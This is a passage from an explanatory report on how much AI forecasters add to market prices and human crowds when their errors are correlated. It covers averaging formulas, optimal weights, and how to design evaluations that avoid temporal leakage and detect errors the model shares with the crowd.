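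The two largest gains in the table come from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, and in both cases the price was probably about ten days old. They are therefore not independent evidence that good forecasters can add this much to a current price.

None of these studies measured how much information the AI systems that caught up with the best human forecasters in mid-2026 add to the market price. Dominus tested 527 entries and found none that beat the market price after correction for multiple comparisons, but a forecaster can add information to the price without beating it. The Metaculus results don't answer the question either, because they compare bots with people, not with a market price.

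The answer may also change as more AI systems trade. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). If many traders use similar models, prices will include the information in those models' forecasts, and a new model may add less information to the price even if it forecasts better than the old ones.

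## How much is another forecaster worth when errors are shared?

Another forecaster adds little to a group if it makes the same errors as the rest. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between forecasts, so ten copies of one language model can be worth less than two independent forecasters. A less accurate forecaster with different information may improve the average more than another copy would.

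### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose k forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased. Each one's departures from the best available probability, q, have a variance of σ², and any two forecasters' departures have a correlation of r. The average of their forecasts then has an excess error of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If the departures were unrelated, averaging n forecasters would leave an excess error of σ²/n. The two amounts are equal when

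n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This n is the effective number of forecasters. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent ones. Ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 are worth 10/7.12, or about 1.4.

| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 50 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
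| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1/r, however many are added. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this limit for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They called the upper bounds "remarkably low" and found that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly.

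This reading of the formula is valid only if r excludes outcome noise. The 0.77 is Spiro's average correlation between three models' signed errors, which include that noise. In the earlier invented example, two forecasters who shared no error had signed errors with a correlation of 0.94. The formula would count them as 1.03 forecasters, but averaging them would halve their excess error, so they are worth two.

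A tester who can estimate the outcome noise can correct for it. Suppose three models each have a Brier score of 0.20, their errors average zero, and the correlation between their signed errors is 0.77. The mean product of two models' errors is then 0.154. If outcome noise is 0.08, subtracting it from both figures leaves a shared error of 0.074 and an excess error of 0.12 for each model, so the correlation to use in the formula is about 0.62. With that correction, the three models are worth about 1.3 forecasters instead of 1.2.

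Zhang used the formula to estimate that three stock-picking models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. That probably understates how independent their judgments were, because models that nearly always say Buy are right and wrong together even if Buy is the best call every time. But it does reflect how little a majority vote among them could achieve.

Averaging also reduces only the excess-error part of the Brier score. If outcome noise is 0.12 and each forecaster's excess error is 0.04, averaging ten forecasters worth 1.4 independent ones lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.149. Ten independent forecasters would lower it to 0.124.

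### How correlated are language models?

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that those sharing a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when they shared neither. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would produce a match a third of the time if a question had three equally tempting wrong answers. The study used two leaderboards and a test of screening job applicants, so it doesn't show how correlated errors are in forecasting.

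*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured error correlations among AI agents that traded with one another in simulated markets or answered questions separately. Agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 across four model families, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent agents. For agents running on different models the correlation was 0.40, and ten would be worth about 2.2. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents of the same kind were each right between 66% and 70% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70% of the time.

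The agents chose between a true and a false answer to questions that invite common misconceptions, so they weren't forecasting. As with exam questions, this removes outcome noise, but it also favours questions on which models trained on similar text fail together. The results are therefore a poor guide to the exact correlations we should expect in forecasts of elections or interest rates.

The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training step that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so going back to the earlier version would make errors more varied but reduce accuracy. Giving each agent a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no apparent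 loss of accuracy, which was nearly as good as using different models.

### When does averaging beat the market price?

Someone who already has a market price needs to know whether averaging a model's forecast with it would help. Aitchison and colleagues give a standard identity that answers this. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members, minus their average squared distance from it. For a model and a market, this becomes

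Brier score of the average = ½ × (model's score + market's score) − ¼ × mean squared disagreement

The average beats the market price when this is lower than the market's own score, which rearranges to

model's score − market's score < ½ × mean squared disagreement

So the model can be less accurate than the market and still help, as long as its Brier score is worse by less than half the mean squared disagreement between them. In both cases below, the model's score is 0.02 worse.

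| | Model | Market | Mean squared disagreement | Largest gap allowed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0975 |
| Fails | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.1025 |

The model is equally accurate in both rows, but in the failing case its errors are too similar to the market's to make up for it being less accurate than the market.

The retrieval system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* narrowly fails this test. Its Brier score was 0.030 worse than the crowd's, and half the mean squared disagreement was about 0.028, so a plain average of the two forecasts would have scored very slightly worse than the crowd alone. The AIA Forecaster passes on the busier markets, where its Brier score was 0.015 worse than the market price's and half the mean squared disagreement was about 0.023.

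Passing the test doesn't mean that the model corrects the errors it shares with the market. In the earlier notation, the mean squared disagreement is var(u) + var(v) and the gap between the scores is var(v) − var(u), so the condition becomes

var(v) < 3 × var(u)

Averaging the model's forecast with the market's reduces their private errors but leaves the shared error, s, unchanged. If the shared error is typically 10 percentage points and the private errors are 5 points each, averaging lowers the excess error from 0.0125 to 0.01125, of which 0.01 comes from the shared error.

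### How much weight should each forecast get?

A plain average gives the model half the weight, which is often too much. The weight that gives the best Brier score is

model's weight = ½ × (1 − gap between the scores ÷ mean squared disagreement)

In the failing case above, the formula gives the model a weight of ½ × (1 − 0.02/0.03), or one sixth. With that weight, the combination scores 0.0992, slightly better than the market's 0.10. Some positive weight helps whenever the gap is smaller than the mean squared disagreement, even if it is more than half of it. If the gap is larger than the mean squared disagreement, the formula gives a negative weight, and it is usually safer to leave the model out.

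Bates and Granger (1969) introduced weights of this kind for forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They set the weights from each forecast's past errors and found that the combination could be more accurate than either forecast alone. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and D. J. Reid with the first general model for combining forecasts in the best way. If the two forecasts' errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of r, the weight on forecast 1 is

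(σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

For unbiased forecasts, this equals the weight above. Outcome noise adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, so it cancels within both the numerator and the denominator. A tester can therefore calculate the weights from ordinary signed errors without knowing q, which isn't possible for the effective number of forecasters.

The formula can favour a weaker source whose errors are less like the market's. Suppose the market price typically misses q by 10 points, and someone can combine that price with one of two sources.

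| Source added | Typical error | Correlation with the market's error | Best weight | Excess error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.0100 |
| Model trained on the same news | 11 points | 0.8 | 27% | 0.0097 |
| Local reporter | 14 points | 0.2 | 30% | 0.0078 |

The reporter is clearly less accurate than the model but deserves slightly more weight, and improves the combination about seven times as much.

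When we combine three forecasts, the least accurate one can get the largest weight, which never happens with two. Suppose a market and a model both typically miss by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A third forecaster who typically misses by 12 points, but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, should get 38% of the weight, and the other two 31% each. This combination has an excess error of 0.0055, compared with 0.0090 for the market and the model combined without the third forecaster.

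Plain averages often do better than calculated weights because the weights are estimated from limited data. In the passing case above, the best weight on the model is 30%. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of that estimate is about 14 percentage points, so weights from about 2% to 58% would fit the data. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a longer record gives steadier weights if the pattern of errors stays the same, but a shorter one may be better if the pattern changes. Developers of AI forecasters replace their models every few months, so a long record may come from a model that is no longer in use.

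### A third-ranked model that helped most

The study by Aitchison and colleagues gives a practical example of a less accurate model adding more than a more accurate one. They looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question on the 113 Metaculus questions among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. They tried all 101 possible combinations with no more than three forecasts from any one model.

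The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok. The researchers then removed each model in turn and looked for the best combination without it. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok lowered the best score by about 1.7 points and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok was only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini could largely replace each other.

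The theory predicts this, but the evidence is thin. The researchers reported no confidence intervals, and they chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on. A loss of 1.7 points per question is about 190 points in total. Lowering the forecast for the right answer from 95% to 50% on two questions would lose almost as many points. The researchers trust the order of the models more than the size of the gaps between them.

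The specially trained model's contribution supports Jacobs's older suggestion, in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, to train experts so that their opinions are relatively independent. Jacobs considered dependence the main difficulty in combining opinions. Developers who train a model only for accuracy may miss the benefit of independence.

### Different forecasters with the same information

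The five models seem to have received the same research for each question, so any differences between their forecasts came from how they used it. Different models given the same misleading article can still make the same mistake.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar developed the partial information framework in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). In this framework, all forecasters start from the same background knowledge and reason correctly, so their forecasts differ only because they use different information. Information here means what a forecaster actually uses, so two people who read the same article but notice different facts have different information.

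The effective-number formula treats a forecaster's departures from q as errors to average away. In the partial information framework, each departure from the starting probability reflects something the forecaster knows, and averaging can lose part of that information. In the earlier coin example, two people who had each seen a different flip come up heads both gave 68%. Their average was also 68%, although the two flips together supported 76%.

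Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell whether they come from two flips or from one. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) therefore distinguishes between the best forecast possible with all the information the forecasters used and the best forecast possible with only their forecasts. The second is generally less accurate. Pushing the average forecast away from 50% can recover some of the lost information, but how far to push depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

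### Five readers of one report

When forecasters' information overlaps, a plain average also gives too much weight to what they all know. Asa Palley and Jack Soll call this the shared-information problem.

Suppose five forecasters have all read the same report, which puts the chance of a ceasefire at 60%. Each also has a private source, and these give 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. All six sources are equally reliable, and their errors are unrelated. Each forecaster sensibly averages the report with their own source, so the five forecasts run from 42.5% to 52.5% and average 47.5%.

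The best combination would count each source once and give 39%. The plain average gives the report half the weight because all five forecasters used it. If each source typically misses by 10 points, the average forecast misses by 5.5 points and the best combination by 4.1. Averaging a thousand forecasters would almost eliminate the private errors, but half of the report's error would remain.

As a remedy, Palley and Soll proposed asking each person to predict the average of the others' forecasts as well. Here, everyone knows that the others have read the report, but nobody knows what their private sources say. Each forecaster therefore expects the others to be closer to the report than they really are, and the average prediction is 53.75%, which is 6.25 points above the average forecast of 47.5%. This gap shows that the report is pulling the forecasts up. Lowering the average forecast by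 the same amount gives 41.25%, much closer to 39%. The method depends on forecasters knowing which information they share, which may not hold for language models that picked up the same story in training.

Forecasters can also share errors without sharing a source. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled experts who each weight a set of clues in their own way and add some random error. In their model, the correlation between experts depends heavily on the correlation between the clues. If two forecasters each rely entirely on a different newspaper, but both papers rewrite the same agency's reports, the forecasts can be almost as similar as if both had read the same paper. If the newspapers correlate at 0.8 and there is no random error, the forecasts also correlate at 0.8.

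Human experts have this problem too. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. However, these correlations are between estimates, not errors, and can be high even when experts share no error.

### Would separate evidence help?

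Nobody seems to have published the most direct experiment, which would give some groups of AI forecasters the same articles and other groups different articles of similar quality, then compare the accuracy of the groups' average forecasts. The AIA Forecaster's ten agents search separately, but they can still find the same articles.

The closest evidence on language models comes from *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), in which three models from different developers tried to work out how 1,189 Kalshi markets had resolved. For each market, every model received the same search results, with up to ten sources. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which would make three such models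 worth about 1.3 to 1.5 independent ones.

Debate lowered the models' accuracy to about 76%, below that of every model alone, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that others had given confidently. When the models answered separately, all three agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those.

These events had already happened, so the models were looking up facts rather than forecasting. If the search results lacked the answer, all three models could easily be wrong together. The study had no comparison group that received different evidence, so it can't show how much of the correlation came from the shared sources and how much from similarities between the models.

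An experiment with people suggests that using different information helps a lot. Keck and Tang asked 152 people for the dates of 40 historical events and, as in their World Cup study, had some answer quickly by intuition and others reason carefully. The average correlation between two people's errors was 0.18 when both reasoned carefully, 0.07 when both used intuition, and −0.03 when one did each.

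In Keck and Tang's study, the average answer from 48 people missed by 88 years if all of them had reasoned carefully, and by 82 years if all had used intuition. A crowd split evenly between the two approaches missed by 52 years, although its members were no more accurate individually and nobody was given extra facts. Keck and Tang argue that intuition and analysis draw on different parts of what people know, which would count as different information in the partial information framework. Asking one language model for both a quick and a careful answer might not produce the same benefit, because both answers could depend on the same mistaken story.

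### Combining people and AI

When Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the human median, the revised forecasts had Brier scores of 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Averaging the model's original forecast with the human median gave a better score of 0.12. A model that is shown the human median can give it any weight, and both models' revisions were less accurate than weighting the two forecasts equally.

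The difference was statistically significant for both models, but the test counted three runs of each model on each question as separate observations. There were only 31 questions, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The test also compared two ways of using the crowd's forecast, so it doesn't show that adding a model improved on the crowd alone.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports a neuroscience test in which adding people improved teams of language models, even though the models were more accurate. Pairing a model with a person also worked better than pairing it with another model. The test used three sizes of Llama 2 and gave more weight to answers that a person or model was confident about. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

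The researchers chose tests on which the models were only a little better than people, because a much better partner leaves less room for improvement. This fits the averaging condition, under which a large gap in accuracy requires large disagreement to offset it.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found that neither averages of several forecasters nor teams of people and AI did better than the best model alone. They asked language models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at most 0.45 for people.

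This result doesn't show that people and AI made the same errors, because the gap in accuracy was too large for an equal average to help. If one ranking has a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome and the other 0.45, their equal-weight average beats 0.74 only if the correlation between the rankings is below about 0.29. But two rankings this accurate would have a correlation of about 0.33 even if their errors were unrelated. A small weight on the human ranking might have helped.

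Gemini was also a hard standard to beat because the researchers identified it as the best model after seeing the results. Someone choosing a model beforehand might have picked a worse one, and averaging the models protects against that. With only 30 projects, Gemini could also have come first by luck.

The best AI systems and the best people are now much closer in accuracy, so averaging their forecasts is more promising. In summer 2026, Metaculus's bot team trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question. With that gap, the average of the two teams' forecasts would have beaten both teams if their forecasts typically differed by more than about five percentage points.

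## How should a test be designed so that shared errors show?

A test can reveal shared errors only if it scores both the model and the consensus against outcomes. The tester also needs to know the market price when each forecast was made and what the model had read by then. The test can still miss a shared error if it has too few questions, or if the tester looks only at questions where the model and the market disagree.

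### Recording the forecast

A model that shares the crowd's mistake can look accurate until the question resolves, so the tester should score only resolved questions. But a question about whether something will happen before 2036 can resolve early only as yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends using only questions for which either answer could be known by the scoring date.

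The market price should come from the same moment as the forecast, since an older price gives the model credit for news that traders hadn't yet seen. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a system that enforces this for Polymarket questions. Each AI system first submits a code computed from its forecasts, which prevents it from changing them later but keeps them hidden. Foresight Arena stores the market prices at the deadline, and the AI systems reveal their forecasts afterwards. This prevents them from copying one another, although they can still copy the market.

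A log of everything the model retrieved helps explain its errors. If a model and a market were both wrong, the log may contain a misleading article that traders had probably read too. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the retrieved evidence for reuse. Every two days in the second half of September 2026, they recorded what four web search services returned for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi. Once the outcomes were known, models forecast from the saved results in date order, without web access.

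Saving the evidence lets a tester change either the model or the search service while keeping the other fixed. With the same model, switching the search service changed the Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models' scores differed by only 0.027 on the same evidence. About four in five links were found by only one service. Testers could use such records to check whether giving models separate evidence makes their errors less alike, which has not yet been tested.

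Tao and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts moved closer together as the event approached, while their accuracy stayed roughly flat. A tester who measured only agreement among the models would have wrongly concluded that the forecasts were improving.

Each model should forecast twice, once without the market price and once with it, in separate sessions so that the first answer doesn't affect the second. The first forecast shows what the model can do alone, and the second shows how far it defers to the market. In ForecastGym, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept about half of its disagreement with the market when it could see prices and trade. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market price's.

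Withholding the market price from the prompt isn't enough if the model can look it up. Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction-market sites, but that still lets through newspaper articles that quote the odds. Tao and colleagues instead hid any search result that showed the question's own market price. To test whether a model shares the market's errors, testers should block the market sites and search the log for quoted odds. They may want to leave the sites open when testing a product for everyday use, because customers will have them too.

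### Leaks from the future

Live tests take months, so researchers often ask about past events and try to restrict the model to older information. Search engines' date filters do this badly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. Date-filtered searches returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned an article from 2016 whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.

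On 93 questions with such a leak, a model scored 0.242 using only clean pages and 0.108 using pages with strong leaks. Tao and colleagues repeated some of their searches after the questions had settled. With one service's date filter on, the outcome was nearly explicit in the results for 92% of questions. Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 with these results and 0.224 with the results recorded live.

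Leaks are especially harmful in a test for shared errors, because they improve the model's score most where the crowd was wrong. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, which multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose a model and a market would both have given 80% to a ceasefire that never came, so each would have a Brier score of 0.64. A leak that moves the model halfway to the outcome takes its forecast to 40% and its score to 0.16, so the model seems to have avoided the market's mistake. If both had given 95% to something that did happen, the same leak would improve the model's score by only about 0.002.

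Researchers often look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison between earlier and later questions for five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, because training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff rules out leaks, or looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff.

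The choice of questions can also give answers away. *Pitfalls* gives the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question has already resolved can work out that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

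*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four safeguards for tests on past events: a date filter, a language model that looks for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on the sites used to resolve questions. These should help, but using evidence recorded before the outcome is safer. The model should also have been released before the events, since stated training cutoffs are unreliable.

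### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an event has a 50% chance, a market says 60% and a model correctly says 50%. If the event happens, the model's Brier score is 0.09 worse than the market's, and if it doesn't, the model's score is 0.11 better. The model's average gain is therefore 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level, a tester needs

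((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 ÷ 0.01)² = 784 independent questions

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the test's power. The number is large because the test has to detect a difference of only five points. The model scores better only if these events happen less than 55% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts, and their true rate is 50%.

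| Market price | Model's forecast (correct) | Average gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 196 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 784 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 3,136 |
| 52% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 19,600 |

Halving the disagreement between the model and the price quadruples the number of questions a test needs. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the general rule that, if q is the true probability, b the price and p the model's forecast, the gain on a question has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². The variance is zero when the model copies the price, so those questions give no evidence of skill. If the model copies the price on four questions out of five and makes the ten-point correction on the fifth, the tester needs almost 4,000 questions.

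These figures also assume that the model is exactly right. If the true probability were 53% instead of 50%, the model would still be much closer than the market, but the tester would need about 4,900 questions.

Questions about the same event provide less information than independent ones. If they come in groups of five and the gains within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions required rises from 784 to about 1,725. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) treated all the forecasts on one market as a single observation, which left 65 observations, enough to detect effects of at least 0.35 standard deviations with 80% power. The ten-point correction above is an effect of only 0.1 standard deviations. Tao and colleagues avoided much of the correlation between questions by using at most one per real-world event. Their budget limited the first batch to 150 questions,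 of which they could score 144, too few to detect such a small correction reliably.

### Looking where the forecasts agree

Measuring the model's gain over the market can't reveal an error they share, however many questions the test includes. If both forecast 60% for events with a 50% chance, the gain is always zero. The tester has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes on questions where the model and the market agree. About 190 independent questions would then be enough for 80% power, because the difference to detect is ten percentage points instead of five.

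This works only if the errors go in the same direction. Suppose both forecasters give every event a 60% chance, but half of the events have a 50% chance and the other half 70%. About 60% will happen, and both forecasters will look well calibrated. The tester therefore needs to group questions by something that might push both forecasts the same way. For example, before the outcomes are known, a tester could use the retrieval log to pick out the questions where most of the retrieved articles pointed towards yes. If these events then happen much less often than both the model and the market forecast, the articles probably pushed both forecasts too high.

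The tester should set the rule for choosing disagreements before the outcomes are known. The rule might include every question on which the model's first forecast differs from the market price by at least ten percentage points. Choosing cases afterward can make a useless model look valuable. Suppose a market correctly prices a set of events at 70%, and a model forecasts 50% every time. The market's expected Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the model's 0.25. But on the events that didn't happen, the market scores 0.49 and the model still scores 0.25. Someone who studied only those events would wrongly conclude that the model had information the market lacked.

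Searching through subgroups causes a similar problem. If a model has no advantage in any of ten unrelated topics, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference significant at the 5% level. Lee and colleagues found that Claude did best when it disagreed with prices near 50%, but they say they don't treat this offline analysis as a validated trading rule. A proper test would apply the same thresholds to a new set of questions.

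ForecastGym's error analysis leaves out every case where the market was as wrong as the forecasting model, which is where shared errors would be. Tao and colleagues selected only forecasts whose Brier scores were more than 0.1 worse than the market's, then used a language model that knew the outcomes to look for the cause. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasting models had missed as to information they had misread. This may well be right, but some forecasts would score that much worse through bad luck alone, and a judge who knows the outcome can easily find a fact that seems to have predicted it.

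### Lucky bets and narrow question sets

A forecaster can top a leaderboard by making one large bet that affects many questions. *Pitfalls* illustrates this with a hidden coin toss that sets the chance of every event in a test to either two thirds or one third. An honest forecaster, not knowing which, says 50% and gets a log score of 0.69. A gambler who always says two thirds gets 0.64 if the guess is right and 0.87 if it is wrong, for a worse average of 0.75. But if a second gambler always says one third and the test has many questions, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

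Suppose a model and a market both overestimate a candidate's chance of winning an election. If the candidate wins, their forecasts on dozens of related questions will look excellent. The shared error will show only if the candidate loses. *Pitfalls* recommends testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that no single event decides all the results.

A test can also miss shared errors because it has too few questions on the topics where they occur. Of 6,402 early ForecastBench questions, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. About half of the Polymarket questions were about sport. In ForecastGym, the models were within 0.004 Brier points of the market on standard sports bets, and almost all of their shortfall against the market came from other subjects, such as album sales and awards. Testers should therefore report results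 for each topic as well as the average.

### Tests that need no consensus

Questions generated from data series can be scored without a human forecast. ForecastBench, for example, includes questions about whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than on another. The model has no market price to copy, and the answer comes from the data. A tester can also ask people the same questions and keep their answers private. If the model and the people then make the same errors, neither can have copied the other. However, these questions resemble statistical exercises, and a model that does well on them may forecast coups or court cases badly.

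Generating questions from news stories gives more variety but can introduce clues to the answers. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so an oddly specific question can suggest that the event took place. One such set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. *Pitfalls* tested a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set. After training on similar questions, the model picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time without reading any news.

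Another approach checks whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance under one wording of a question and 40% under another. The trader buys at 40% and sells at 70%. The prices move as the trader buys and sells, which limits the profit. Moving a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The trader gets the largest guaranteed profit by moving both prices to 55.5%.

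| | From the 70% price | From the 40% price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.232 | +0.327 | +0.095 |
| Event doesn't happen | +0.394 | −0.299 | +0.095 |

The trader wins 0.095 either way, which is the model's inconsistency score. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster would score about 0.01 for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

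One study tested about a dozen forecasters based on language models with ten kinds of consistency checks. The average inconsistency score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions made from news, so more consistent models were usually more accurate. A second measure of inconsistency gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The best single check, on conditional probabilities, reached 0.92, but with so few forecasters and so many checks, that figure is probably partly luck. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions.

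Some of the relationship exists because better models do better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those for the trader's winnings. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found a closer relationship for stock price forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency also distinguished 101 of 105 pairs of models, while Brier scores distinguished only 32.

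Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove inconsistencies, accuracy did not reliably improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) improved both by going back to the model's reasoning on each related question before reconciling the forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on forecasting questions and reduced its inconsistency by 15% overall, but the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Simple checks may also stop being useful for comparing models, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested already did very well on two such checks.

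A perfectly consistent forecaster can still share the crowd's error. In the earlier ceasefire example, hopeful reports led both a model and a market to put the chance of a ceasefire by the end of March at 80% instead of 30%. The model might also give a 20% chance of no ceasefire by then, and an 85% chance of one by the end of April. These forecasts are consistent, but the first is still 50 points too high. Consistency checks compare forecasts with one another, so they can't detect a false belief behind all of them. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. A model that copies market prices might too, because traders profit by removing inconsistencies between related markets.

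### What to ask for in a results table

A results table should let readers distinguish accuracy from closeness to the market. Its notes should give the time of each recorded price, the search tools and blocked sites, and the rule for grouping questions. The figures below are invented. The two "both agree" columns cover questions where the model's and the market's probabilities were both above 50% and within five points of each other. With the price hidden from the model, its forecasts seem to add a little information to the market's, but on the 240 questions where the two agreed, events happened nine points less often than both sets of probabilities predicted. Comparing the forecasts with the price alone would have missed that error.

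| Forecaster | Resolved questions (separate events) | Brier score | Gain over the price (95% interval) | Mean squared distance from the price | Contribution beyond the price | Both agree: average forecast | Both agree: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price at forecast time | 1,000 (800) | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | n/a |
| Model, price hidden | 1,000 (800) | 0.130 | −0.010 (−0.017 to −0.003) | 0.020 | 0.003 nats | 74% | 65% |
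| Model, price shown | 1,000 (800) | 0.120 | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.003) | 0.004 | 0.002 nats | 75% | 67% |
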